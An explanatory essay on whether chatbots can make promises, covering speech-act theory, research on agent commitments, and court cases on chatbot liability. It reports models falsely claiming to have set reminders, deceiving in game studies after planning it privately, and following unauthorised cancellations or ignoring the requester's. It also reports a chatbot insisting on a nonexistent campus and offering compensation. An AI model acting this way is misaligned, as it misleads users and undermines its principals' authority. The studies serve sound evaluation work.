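# Can AI systems make promises, and who is bound when a chatbot makes one?

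## What does it take to make a promise?

When one party makes a promise to another, it commits to doing, or not doing, a particular thing. People promise to repay loans, arrive on time or marry, and businesses promise repairs and delivery dates. Chatbots now produce sentences worded as promises. When a business uses a chatbot, a language model (software trained on large amounts of text to continue and answer it) generates the words, and often no employee sees them before the customer does.

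When a chatbot appears to promise something and it turns out badly, we need to ask separately whether the model itself owes anything, whether somebody else does, and whether the promised act was possible in the first place. A company may owe money over a promise its chatbot had no way to keep. In the 1960s, philosophers of language worked out what a promise requires, with human speakers in mind. Lawyers had done so for their own purposes long before that.

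Suppose a customer is chatting with the assistant on a furniture shop's website about a second-hand desk. She reads "I'll remind you at 9 tomorrow", "Refunds can be claimed within 90 days" and "You can have it for $500". Suppose for now that a human clerk typed all three, because philosophers dispute whether a model can take the clerk's place.

### Speech acts and commissives

A speech act is something a person does by saying something, such as asserting, ordering or promising. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin popularized the idea, and the American philosopher John Searle systematized it. In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), Searle sorted speech acts into five classes, mainly by their purpose. Assertions present something as true. Directives, such as orders and questions, are attempts to get the hearer to do something. Commissives, such as promises, pledges and offers, commit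 the speaker to a future course of action. Expressives, such as thanks and apologies, convey the speaker's attitude to something the speaker assumes is true. Declarations, such as an employer's "You're fired", change a situation because the right person says so.

Assertions and commissives differ in what has to change when the words don't match the world. Searle borrows an illustration from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from his wife's list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes, so the two end up with identical lists. If both lists say "bacon" but the man bought pork chops, the detective can correct his mistake by changing the word on his list, but the shopper can't correct his that way.

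The clerk's sentence about 90-day refunds works like the detective's list. If the shop's real limit is 30 days, the sentence is false and somebody should correct it. "I'll remind you at 9 tomorrow" works like the shopper's list, because if no reminder comes, changing the sentence doesn't fix the failure. An owner who sets the shop's terms might type the same sentence about refunds and thereby make 90 days the policy, which would be a declaration. A clerk without that authority can only report the policy, rightly or wrongly.

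### Searle's conditions

Searle (1965), in *What is a Speech Act?*, listed nine conditions that together make an utterance a sincere promise without defect. He repeated the list almost word for word in *The structure of illocutionary acts*, the third chapter of *Speech Acts* (1969). Philosophers often call such conditions felicity conditions. Some are needed for the act to happen at all, while others are needed only for it to be free of defects. Searle and Vanderveken (1985) point out in *Foundations of Illocutionary Logic* that a private person who says "I hereby excommunicate you" has excommunicated nobody, but someone who makes a statement on wholly inadequate evidence has still made it, though defectively.

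Several of the nine conditions apply to any serious speech. The speaker and hearer must both know the language and be conscious of what they are doing. Neither may be acting in a play, joking or speaking under threat. The speaker must also intend the hearer to recognize the intention behind the words from their ordinary meaning. The remaining conditions are specific to promising.

A promise has to be about a future act of the speaker. Nobody can promise to have done something last week, or promise that someone else will do something, though a person can promise to see to it that they do. "I'll remind you at 9 tomorrow" meets this requirement. A clerk who says "Refunds can be claimed within 90 days" has not, at least on the face of it, mentioned any act of their own.

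The hearer must also want the act, and the speaker must believe that they do, which separates promises from threats. Searle reads a teacher who tells a lazy student "I promise you I will give you a failing grade" as giving a warning, and using "I promise" only because it is among the strongest ways to mark commitment in English. It also must not be obvious to both parties that the speaker would do the thing anyway. For example, a happily married man who promises his wife that he won't desert her in the next week will worry her more than he comforts her.

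Then come two intentions, which are easy to run together. The speaker intends to do the act; Searle calls this the sincerity condition. The speaker also intends that the words will place him under an obligation to do it, and this is the essential condition, the one that makes the utterance a promise and not a forecast or a statement of plans. Searle's example is Mr Pickwick, the Dickens character whose landlady believes he has proposed to her. He made no promise of marriage, Searle argues, because he had no intention of taking on that obligation. (In the novel the jury finds for the landlady all the same.)

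A speaker can make a promise without using the word "promise". Kissine (2008), in *From predictions to promises*, points out that a plain "I'll proof-read your paper for tomorrow" normally puts the speaker under an obligation, but that the speaker can cancel this effect by adding "I can't promise, though". If the speaker has said "I promise that I'll proof-read your paper", adding those words makes sense only as taking the promise back. The clerk's message about the reminder is therefore a promise by default. If the clerk had typed "I'll try to remind you, but set an alarm in case", the customer would have had much less reason to complain.

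### Insincere promises and impossible ones

The list covers only honest promisers. A clerk who types "I'll remind you" without intending to do so fails the sincerity condition, yet most people would say he made a dishonest promise. Searle agrees, and changes that condition so that the speaker need only intend that his words will make him responsible for intending to do the act. The evidence for this is that "I promise to do it but I do not intend to" sounds absurd, whoever says it and whatever they privately intend. Austin had also held, in a passage that *How to Do Things with Language* reproduces, that the false promiser does promise, but in bad faith.

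Ogleznev (2019), in *Is Searlean Insincere Promise a Speech Act?*, rejects Searle's amended condition, which requires the speaker to take responsibility for intending to perform, whether or not he has that intention. He objects that the condition no longer distinguishes sincere promises from insincere ones, but this does not seem to count against Searle, who says he wants the amended analysis to be neutral on sincerity. Ogleznev also objects that Searle leaves unclear how being responsible for an intention relates to being under an obligation, and this objection has some force. He concludes that there is no promise without the intention to perform, which has the awkward result that a liar could escape a promise by proving that he lied. Searle's amendment matters a good deal for speakers whose inner states are hard to establish, because it makes promising depend on what the speaker takes responsibility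 for rather than on what the speaker intends.

None of the nine conditions requires the speaker to be able to do what he promises. Searle explained in 1965 that a sincere promiser believes the act is possible, but that a separate condition for this is unnecessary because intending to do something already entails thinking it possible. The 1969 list, which Ogleznev sets out in full, has no ability condition either. In 1985, however, Searle and Vanderveken made it a preparatory condition of every commissive that the speaker can do what he commits himself to. They added that preparatory conditions are states of affairs, not states of the speaker's mind.

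If the clerk honestly but wrongly believes that the shop's calendar sends reminders, he meets all the 1969 conditions. On the 1985 account, his promise is defective, however confident he was. Neither account implies that he promised nothing, because Searle and Vanderveken allow that an act can succeed while a preparatory condition fails. In an extreme example that Kissine repeats, a person who wrongly believes in Satan can promise to kill him. But a speaker cannot consistently promise to do something while denying that he can do it.

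### To whom the promiser owes it, and why

The duty not to injure people is owed to everyone, but a promiser owes performance only to the person who received the promise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) notes. The encyclopedia quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who described the recipient as having a temporary authority over the promiser's will in one specific matter. David Owens has argued more recently that people want such authority for its own sake. If you promise me a lift home, for example, I may have an interest in deciding whether you drive me, apart from my interest in knowing whether you will.

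The power to release the promiser follows from this authority. Ogleznev, drawing on Margaret Gilbert, says that promisers cannot free themselves and have to wait for the other person to let them go. If the customer writes back "Don't bother, I've set an alarm", the clerk no longer owes her the reminder, but he still owes it if he simply decides at 8:55 that it is too much trouble. A private vow to get up earlier doesn't need a hearer, so there may be nobody who could waive it.

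Philosophers have long puzzled over how saying a few words can create an obligation. David Hume compared it to transubstantiation, the change that Catholics believe a priest's words bring about in bread and wine. He argued that promising depends on human convention and makes no sense without it. Searle takes a similar view of the language of promising. He writes that asking how a promise can create an obligation is like asking how a touchdown can create six points: the rules of the activity make the one count as the other. A philosopher who wants the practice to explain the moral duty to keep a promise, as well as what a promise is, must add a reason for respecting the practice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that reason is usually a prior obligation to the convention or to the people who take part in it.

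On the rival account, the duty comes from the expectations the promiser creates. The clerk led the customer to count on a reminder, so she set no alarm. He would wrong her by failing to give it, because he encouraged her to take that risk. T. M. Scanlon is the best-known recent defender of a view of this kind. This account needs no special rule about promising, and it easily explains why the injured party is the customer and not the public at large, which is where the practice account looks weakest.

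The two accounts differ when a customer never believed the clerk. She thinks shop assistants forget everything, so she sets her own alarm. If the clerk then forgets, he has still broken a promise according to the practice account. On the expectation account, it is hard to say what he has done wrong, though many people feel that he has done something wrong. The expectation account may also be circular. A hearer usually expects performance because she thinks the promise binds, so her expectation can hardly be the whole explanation of why it binds. Neither account is generally accepted.

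### The legal counterparts

Lawyers sort the clerk's sentences in much the same way, under other names. A representation is an assertion of fact that someone else may act on. An offer is a promise on stated terms that takes effect if the other side accepts them. Searle and Vanderveken analyse an offer as a promise conditional on the hearer's acceptance, and say that English and American contract law has exactly this structure. On their account, a contract is a pair of commitments, each made in return for the other. Courts in those countries therefore do not normally enforce a promise for which the other side gave nothing, though they make some exceptions for people who have relied on one.

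For Searle, whether someone has made a promise depends on what the speaker meant, or at least meant to answer for. Courts generally apply an objective test when deciding whether two parties made a contract. They consider what a reasonable person in the hearer's position would have taken the words and conduct to mean. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a farm owner and his wife had signed a note on the back of a restaurant bill agreeing to sell their farm for $50,000, and the owner later said he had been joking. A joke is not a promise under Searle's first condition, but Virginia's highest court made the couple sell because a reasonable buyer would have thought the deal serious.

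The test exists for a practical reason, which is that a buyer can see the note but not that it was meant as a joke. The test also protects speakers, because a hearer who knows or ought to know that the words were not serious cannot hold the speaker to them. What a hearer ought to know varies with local custom. Ogleznev reports the linguist Inge Egner's finding that in some West African communities "I will come to the ceremony" can be a courtesy that both sides understand is not a commitment. A reasonable hearer there would not take the words as a promise, although a hearer in London would rely on them.

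### When the three sentences fail

If the customer gets no reminder at nine o'clock, the clerk has broken his promise. He owes her a late reminder if it would still be useful, and otherwise an apology and perhaps some effort to make up for what she lost. If he learned overnight that the shop had no way of sending reminders, he owed her a prompt warning, while she could still set an alarm. She probably has no claim in contract law, since she paid nothing for the reminder, unless it was part of a service she had bought.

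The refund sentence fails in a different way. She buys the desk, tries to return it on day 60 and learns that the limit was 30 days. If the clerk merely reported the policy, he broke no promise to her. But he presented something as true, and Searle and Vanderveken hold that anyone who does so is supposed to have grounds for it. So he owes her a correction, and possibly compensation if he was careless and she lost money by believing him. The amount may differ from what she would get for a broken promise. For a broken contract, common-law courts generally aim to put the victim where she would have been if the contract had been performed, here with her $500 back. For a careless falsehood, they aim to put her where she would have been if nobody had misled her, and she might have bought the desk anyway and kept it. Her lawyer would therefore argue that a reasonable customer, reading those words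 in the shop's own chat window before paying, would take them to mean "we will refund you if you ask within 90 days", which is a promise by the shop and a term of the sale.

The clerk's offer, "You can have it for $500", doesn't oblige the shop to hand over the desk until the customer accepts. If the shop withdraws the offer while she is still thinking, she usually has no claim. Once she answers "I'll take it", the shop owes her the desk and she owes the shop $500. If a manager then explains that the clerk meant $900, he is making the same excuse as the farm owner. The manager would have a stronger case if the desk were plainly a $9,000 antique, because a reasonable customer would then have suspected a mistake and asked.

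## Can a language model itself make a promise, and can it keep one?

Now suppose a language model takes the clerk's place. The shop's chatbot writes what the clerk would have typed, "I'll remind you at 9 tomorrow", and the customer sets no alarm. But the clerk had intentions, and he stood to lose something by breaking his word. Philosophers disagree about whether a model has intentions or anything to lose, and about how much that matters.

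### Does the model mean it?

Searle's conditions require a promiser to intend to take on an obligation. In 1980, Searle argued that a computer doesn't understand or intend anything just by running a program. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rulebook that lets him write suitable answers to Chinese questions. People outside think they are dealing with a Chinese speaker, but the man understands none of it. If a model is in the same position, its message about the reminder lacks the intention that would make it a promise. The usual objection is that the man is only part of the system, and the whole system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle replied that the man could memorize the rulebook and still not understand Chinese, but philosophers have not settled the matter.

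*LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (Tiehen 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Tiehen leaves open whether models have intentions, but argues that they can't have intentions about anyone's mind. He starts from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's claim that you can never tell what causes what from correlations alone. For example, church records from 1600 to 1836 in Murcia, Spain, show that rain was 71% more likely on days when the local church had held prayers for it within the past month. The likely explanation is that droughts make people pray and also tend to end in rain, but the correlation would look the same if the prayers worked.

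Tiehen argues that a language model can't make a promise because it doesn't understand minds. He says it learns only correlations between pieces of text, so it has no grasp of causes, and understanding minds requires understanding what beliefs, desires and intentions cause people to do. On his account, a speaker who promises must intend the hearer to recognize his intention, which requires some idea of what an intention is. Tiehen works out this last step for assertions and extends it to promises on the common assumption that all speech acts rest on such intentions. He grants that the argument may fail on theories of speech acts that don't require speakers to think about anyone's thoughts.

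The inference from Pearl's work to language models is open to doubt. Text contains many explicit statements about causes, written by people who had discovered those causes. An AI agent (software that uses a language model to take actions as well as produce text) also runs commands and receives the results, which is closer to intervening in the world than to watching it.

Models also do well on tests of reasoning about minds. In one study that Tiehen discusses, GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, correctly answered 93% of questions about six nested layers of belief and desire, compared with 82% for people. Tiehen replies that a model can learn which words occur near "belief" without having any idea what a belief is. He would find it much stronger evidence if models regularly appeared to lie to achieve their goals. *When Agents Lie* (2026) offers some evidence of this kind, from ten-round games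 in which three leading models publicly announced their moves. When a model then did something else, it had usually written the deviation into its private plan beforehand. Where deception was most common, it had done so in over 90% of cases. Tiehen could answer that the models learned this pattern from text as well, but then it is hard to see what behaviour could count against his view.

### Promises made for someone else

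The customer may have a promise even if the model means nothing by its words. A printed guarantee has no intentions, and it still binds the manufacturer. Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, suggests treating a machine's output similarly, as proxy speech, which counts as the speech act of the person or company that law or convention makes responsible for it. Nickel thinks it absurd to hold the computer itself accountable for a promise, though he allows that sometimes nobody is accountable. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, report that most critics of machine decision-making conclude that responsibility must always rest with a human being.

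The philosophers Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, who defended a proxy account in 2022, assign responsibility to the engineers who designed the system. For a shop's chatbot that seems the wrong choice. The engineers have never heard of the desk or the customer, whereas the shop owns the desk, put the chatbot on its website and will take her money. The proxy account therefore handles "You can have it for $500" easily if the proxy speaks for the shop. It is less comfortable with a sentence that nobody at the shop planned or would have approved. (Courts have their own reasons for holding companies to such sentences.)

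Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, accepts the proxy account for simple assistants. If you order chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and receive socks, Amazon, not Alexa, owes you an apology. He objects to applying the account to more sophisticated systems, such as an imaginary "Alexa 2.0" that spends about a year learning its owner's habits. The manual warns buyers to expect mistakes in the meantime. After giving a film's starting time in the wrong time zone, the assistant apologizes and adds, "I promise to be more careful about the time in the future". The owner now expects something that Amazon never committed to, and Amazon's engineers can neither foresee nor control what the assistant will say next.

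Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap. A responsibility gap arises when people would normally look for someone to hold responsible but no one fits. In ordinary cases, such as a self-driving car crash, the whole community has an interest in who is responsible. But a promise creates a duty to one particular person, and Löhr thinks the company's duties can differ from those the conversation seems to give the chatbot. He sees two ways to resolve this. We could say that such systems don't speak at all, but then we have no words for what they do. Or we could widen our notion of responsibility to include them, which he prefers.

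In Löhr's strongest example, the owner wants a product that is not yet on sale, and the assistant "promises" to buy it as soon as it becomes available but never does. Amazon can check that the program works properly but can't find out why this purchase failed, and Löhr concludes that no human can fill the gap.

That conclusion doesn't follow. Foresight and control matter when we ask whether a company is to blame, but a promiser often takes on the risk of failures he can't foresee. A removal firm that loses your piano, for example, owes you for it even if it can't explain the loss. Amazon may well owe the owner something if it sold the assistant as a device that makes purchases. Löhr also doesn't say whether the assistant had any way of watching for the product's release. If it had none, the failure was certain from the moment it spoke, and the company that configured it could have known this.

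The apology about the film is a better example of a gap, because no one at Amazon committed to being careful about time zones. Löhr thinks that if we say nobody promised anything, we cannot describe the exchange, but Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, offers a way to do so. He treats talking to a chatbot as make-believe, in which the output is literally meaningless but has a meaning within the fiction. An owner could then say that the assistant promised, much as a theatregoer says that Hamlet promised, without supposing that anyone owes her anything. This account suits idle conversation better than the reminder, because the customer who set no alarm was not engaged in make-believe.

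### Promises without intentions

In *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, Chris Cousens, a philosopher at the University of Glasgow, would drop the requirement of intention. Cousens argues that people who receive a promise, an order or a job offer by email can no longer be sure that a human wrote it. If speech acts require a speaker's intention, they can't be confident that any of these messages is genuine. Cousens proposes that a message's force depends on what it adds to the "conversational score", the philosopher David Lewis's term for the running record of a conversation, which includes what each side may now take for granted. The chatbot's message entitles the customer to ask at 9:05 where her reminder is, which on this view is enough to make it a promise.

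Cousens admits that the proposal may mean people can perform speech acts without intending to. Mr Pickwick, for example, might be engaged to his landlady even though he never meant to propose. This won't much bother anyone who likes the objective test in contract law. A harder problem is identifying who is bound. The record may show that someone owes the customer a reminder at nine, but it also has to show whether that is the shop or the model.

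If the model itself is bound by a promise, we need to know what it would mean for a model to owe something. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for making assertions: an entity must produce outputs whose function is to describe things, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. They think that models fine-tuned for correctness may meet the first requirement but fail the second. In a passage that Löhr quotes, they explain that people can lower their opinion of a chatbot and send its developer bad feedback, but neither is bad for the chatbot, because it has no interests. They wrote about assertion, but their point applies at least as well to promises, since someone who breaks a promise must answer for it to the other person. A developer can retrain a model that breaks its word, but this doesn't punish the model any more than recalibrating a faulty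 thermostat punishes the thermostat.

A dying man can make a promise even with no reputation left to protect, so this may seem to ask too much. But he can at least feel ashamed if he breaks it, and it is not clear that a model can. Whether models have interests is also disputed. If having goals is enough, some AI agents may already have interests, but if interests require feelings, nobody knows whether any model has them. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) expect existing theories of assertion to prove too closely modelled on humans, and recommend abstracting from the human case before applying them to machines. On this approach, one could count a model as a promiser if it merely adjusts its behaviour after complaints. Its promise would be worth little to the customer, and less than one from the shop, because the model could not pay her, might not remember her the next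 day and would lose nothing by breaking its promise.

### Promises that nothing can carry out

The customer also wants to know whether the reminder will come. Researchers can help answer this by testing whether a model is able to do what it says, whether it tracks its promises, and whether it keeps them when it would gain by breaking them. These tests can't show whether the model owes anything, because a person who breaks every promise still owes what he promised, and an alarm clock owes nothing however reliable it is.

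Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, studied ability. They call a promise an empty commitment if the agent is supposed to keep it after its current turn ends, but has neither the tools nor the runtime to do so. (The runtime is the software that decides when the model runs. A typical chatbot runs only when the user sends a message.) Such a promise can fail in three ways:

- The agent has no tool for the act, as when it says "I'll email you the receipt" and can't send email.
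- The agent will not be running at the right moment, as with "I'll remind you tomorrow" when it has no scheduler.
- The act belongs to someone else whom the agent has no means of asking, as with "A colleague will call you back".

In each case someone who knows the agent's configuration can tell at once that the promise is empty, without waiting for nine o'clock.

Tang and colleagues wrote or collected 293 requests that invite such promises, for instance to remember an allergy for next time or to report when a piece of software has finished building. They gave these requests to four small open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) in five setups. One setup had no tools, another had basic tools such as a clock and a calculator, and the other three each had the basic tools plus a scheduler, a memory or a way to pass requests to human staff. With no tools and no information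 about the runtime, the models failed in 45.9% of replies. Most of these failures were empty commitments, but in 8.7% of replies the model claimed to have done something it had not, such as setting a reminder. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much more capable OpenAI model, failed in 4.4%. It mostly told users it couldn't do what they asked.

The researchers then tried three remedies on the small models: stating the facts about the runtime in the prompt, adding instructions to use the right tool or admit there was none, and having an automated checker flag bad replies for the model to rewrite.

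| Remedy | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Change in refusals of feasible requests, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 15% | – |
| Facts about the runtime | 25% | 15% | +2 points |
| Instructions | 5% | 10% | +9 points |
| Checking and rewriting | 3% | 2% | +1 point |

Stating the facts took no extra resources and nearly halved the failures when the models had no tools. It made no difference when they had a scheduler, because the remaining failures were often cases where a model promised a reminder and never called the tool. The models didn't call the scheduler for 7.6% of the promises that needed it. Rewriting flagged replies looks best in the table, partly because the same checker flagged the replies and scored the results.

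The small models' 45.9% failure rate is too high because GPT-6.1 Sol, which judged the replies, was too strict. When people labelled a sample of replies, they agreed with only 69% of its failure verdicts. If all such disputed cases count as successes, the small models' failure rate is still at least 31.5%. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged its own replies, so its own failure rate of 4.4% is less certain. The 45.9% figure also does not describe ordinary use. The researchers found no suitable requests in two large collections of chatbot conversations, so they wrote just over half of the set from templates. On requests taken from real voice-assistant commands, the small models failed about a quarter of the time.

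These promises are defective in Searle and Vanderveken's sense, though not necessarily void. The results also bear on who is at fault, since a business that tells its model nothing about the runtime is like a shop that never tells a new clerk that the calendar doesn't send reminders.

### Keeping track of what is owed

An agent that can do what it promised may still lose track of whether the promise stands. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simulated company chat in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* In a typical episode, Alice asks the assistant to book a room once the agenda is final, and the assistant agrees. Then Alice, a colleague she has put in charge, another colleague, her manager or a bot calls off the booking. Later, the assistant gets a message that the agenda is final and either books the room or doesn't. The assistant made its promise to Alice, so normally only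 she or someone she has authorized can release it from that promise. The researchers built 1,440 such episodes, varying the task, the speaker, the wording and the delay, and tested six models on them.

The models failed in two opposite ways. When a colleague with no authority told GPT-6.1 Sol directly not to go ahead, it dropped the promise in 83% of runs, mostly without asking anyone. It never went ahead after Alice herself had cancelled. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, still booked the room in 69% of runs after Alice had cancelled, typically a few turns after acknowledging her message.

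Half of the episodes included a one-paragraph policy that allowed only the requester or someone they named to cancel, and instructed the assistant to check any other cancellation with the requester. After messages from people or bots without authority, GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise in 28% of runs without the policy and 1% with it. The 28% figure is lower than 83% because the model usually checked when the message was only a hint or came from a bot. Qwen3.5-9B got no better at respecting Alice's own cancellation, and acted against it in 75% of runs.

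The policy failed there because that model's errors did not come from lacking the rule. When Wei and colleagues had the models keep a written ledger of their promises, Qwen3.5-9B carried out cancelled promises in only 6% of runs, down from 67% (counting cancellations by either Alice or her chosen colleague). Without the policy, however, the models often recorded cancellations from people who had no right to make them, so they needed both the ledger and the policy. Another model, GPT-6 Luna, handled 49% of episodes fully correctly with the policy alone and 83% with both.

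These chats were all scripted, and a new human assistant might also believe a colleague who said a meeting had been cancelled. Still, a promise is not much use to Alice if anyone can cancel it. A model's obedience to Alice also doesn't show that it recognizes her authority, since GPT-6.1 Sol obeyed her colleagues nearly as readily.

### Breaking an announcement for gain

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used six standard games from economics to study what models do when they can gain by breaking their word. In one game, each of three players has five tokens and decides how many to put into a pool, which grows by half and is then shared equally. Each token in the pool returns half a token to every player, so a player who promises five and gives none gains two and a half tokens, and each of the others loses the same amount. The researchers told a model what it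 and the other players had publicly announced, then asked for its actual move.

Across nine models, the move differed from the one announced in 56.6% of scenarios, with individual models ranging from 29% to 68%. On average, models deviated 72.9% of the time when they could gain by it without making the group worse off, and 38.4% of the time when the gain would come at the group's expense. Most of the models' written explanations for these moves showed little or no sign of awareness that they were breaking their word.

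It is doubtful that these were broken promises, because the researchers assigned the announcements and instructed each model to maximize its own payout. In some games, backing out also gave nobody reason to mind. If two players have announced that they will volunteer for a task that needs only one, one of them can back out without harming the others. Shi and colleagues argue, reasonably, that models which break assigned commitments would probably break their own too, but a person who reads "you publicly announced five" on a card may not feel bound by it either. In *When Agents Lie*, the same model could be completely honest in one game and deviate almost every time in another, so a model's record in one setting is weak evidence of whether it will keep its word in the next.

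## When must a company answer for what its chatbot said?

A customer who loses money because of a chatbot usually wants it back from the company, whether or not the model itself owes anything. The best-known ruling on such a claim is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, Canada. The case concerns a sentence very like the furniture shop's "Refunds can be claimed within 90 days".

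### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because a close relative has died. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could still get the reduced rate if they filled in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the site, where the airline said it did not accept requests after travel.

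Moffatt booked his outbound flight that day and his return flight on 16 November, then applied for the reduction on 17 November. In February 2023, after weeks of emails, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link. The airline did not pay the refund.

Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal claim. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, treated it as one of negligent misrepresentation, the civil wrong of carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and suffers loss. A claimant must prove five things, and Rivers found all of them:

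- **Duty of care.** Air Canada owed Moffatt reasonable care because it was selling a service to a consumer.
- **A false or misleading statement.** The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's own policy page.
- **Carelessness.** The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It replied that the right answer was on the linked page, but could not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another.
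- **Reasonable reliance.** Moffatt had no reason to know that the page was right and the chatbot wrong.
- **Loss.** Moffatt would not have flown at such short notice at full fare, and had looked into the discount before booking and pursued it afterwards.

Air Canada also argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission", though the airline may not have meant that. He answered that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The airline's argument would have been weak even without the separate-entity theory, because companies are ordinarily liable for careless statements that their human employees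 make at work.

Finally, the airline relied on its tariff, the published terms on which it carries passengers. It described those terms but did not provide a copy, so Rivers held that it had not proved a defence based on the contract. He did not decide whether the terms would have protected the airline.

### What Moffatt received

Moffatt told the tribunal that an Air Canada employee had quoted about $380 for each flight by phone. The airline offered no other figure, and Rivers assumed that if it had had a better one, it would have produced it. He then added taxes and charges to the reduced fares and subtracted the total from what Moffatt had paid. Two of his sums are wrong by $10 each, both in the airline's favour:

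| | Tribunal's figure | Correct sum |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for both flights ($794.98 + $845.38) | $1,630.36 | $1,640.36 |
| Vancouver to Toronto at the reduced fare ($380 + $62.12 + $22.11) | $474.23 | $464.23 |
| Toronto to Vancouver at the reduced fare ($380 + $67.12 + $58.13) | $505.25 | $505.25 |
| Damages | $650.88 | $670.88 |

Air Canada had to pay $812.02, including $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The damages should have been $20 higher by the tribunal's method. Rivers also changed Moffatt's claimed difference of $880.36 to $870.36, although Moffatt had added up the fares correctly.

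Rivers also measured the loss in a slightly odd way. He used the measure for negligent misrepresentation, not the one for breach of contract. Since he accepted that Moffatt would not have flown if told the truth, he compared the price paid with the market value of the flights. But he took the bereavement fare as the market value, though most passengers presumably paid more. Moffatt therefore received the refund the chatbot had described, and did about as well as if the tribunal had enforced the chatbot's statement as a promise. Rivers could have justified the award more simply by reasoning that a correct answer would have told Moffatt to apply before travelling, and the airline would then have charged the reduced fare from the start.

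### What the case did not decide

Rivers never asked whether Air Canada had promised Moffatt anything. The chatbot stated a policy, which is an assertion rather than a commitment to act, and the claim was for carelessness, not breach of contract. The decision would give little help to a customer who was told by a shop's chatbot, "I'll remind you at 9 tomorrow." That sentence doesn't misstate any existing policy, though it might imply that the shop can send reminders.

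The case may not concern a language model. Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it some weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chatbot may have been an older kind that picks from replies written in advance. If so, a person at the airline or its supplier wrote the mistaken sentence, and it is easy to see who was careless. A company using a language model might argue that nobody wrote the sentence or could have predicted it. Rivers's reasoning, that a company is responsible for its whole website, seems to cover language models too, but he didn't have to address that argument.

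The decision carries little weight as a precedent. Common-law judges have to follow the courts above them, and a small-claims tribunal is near the bottom. *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, discusses the decision alongside a German ruling and says that neither comes from a high-level court. That is accurate for the tribunal but understates the rank of the German court, which has only the Federal Court of Justice above it in such cases.

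### The clinic whose chatbot invented qualifications

In April 2025, a visitor to the website of Aesthetify, a German cosmetic treatment company, asked its chatbot whether the company's managing directors, the well-known media figures Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said they were and offered an appointment. In reply to further questions, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and "aesthetic treatments", titles that do not exist in Germany. Both men are doctors, but neither had completed any specialist training, and nothing else on the website suggested they had.

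Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued Aesthetify, and on 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled in the association's favour on every point. The court relied on section 5 of Germany's Unfair Competition Act, which prohibits misleading commercial practices likely to lead consumers into decisions they would not otherwise make. The association therefore did not have to show that any patient had believed the chatbot or lost money. The court ordered the company to stop making the three claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and to pay €260 for the association's warning letter.

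Aesthetify argued that the chatbot's answers were not its own conduct, because the chatbot worked autonomously and no human had decided on them. The dispute was about attribution, the legal step of treating a system's output as the act of a particular person or company. The judges relied on a 2021 ruling in which the Federal Court of Justice treated contracts assembled by a website's software as the work of the business that ran the website. They acknowledged that the older software might differ from the chatbot in that it combined passages written by humans, but thought this unimportant. Aesthetify had chosen to use the chatbot, had set the limits of its task and could change its behaviour. The judges therefore saw the chatbot as a technical means of talking to customers, not as a third party for whose wrongdoing the company might be less responsible. This is close to the philosophers' proxy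 account, with the deployer (the business that puts the chatbot in front of customers) as the speaker.

The judges thought the best evidence that Aesthetify controlled its chatbot was its response to the complaint. The company quickly added an instruction to answer neutrally about specialist titles and a filter that blocked the German word for "specialist". The court also said that, even if the company were liable only for failing to take precautions, it should have expected patients to ask about its doctors' qualifications and should have checked the answers before putting the chatbot online. This addresses the objection that blocking a known error is much easier than foreseeing an unknown one. The judges left open whether a company must also answer for false statements that a user provokes with leading questions.

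In June 2026 the ruling was not yet final, and the court had given permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice (CMS, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH*, 2026).

### The chatbot that offered 100,000 yuan

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China decided a case in which the chatbot did produce something worded as a promise. In June 2025, a man surnamed Liang used a general-purpose chatbot to look up university admissions, and it described a campus that does not exist. Huanqiu's *“如果生成内容有误,我将赔偿您10万元”,全国首例因“AI幻觉”引发的侵权案在杭州宣判*, a Chinese news report, reproduces the exchange. When Liang called the chatbot a liar, it repeated that the campus was real and added that it would pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong and that he could sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. It acknowledged the mistake only when he showed it the university's admissions information.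 He then sued the developer in that court, but for 9,999 yuan.

The court announced its judgment against him on 29 December 2025, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), and the Chinese press reported it widely in January. Neither side appealed.

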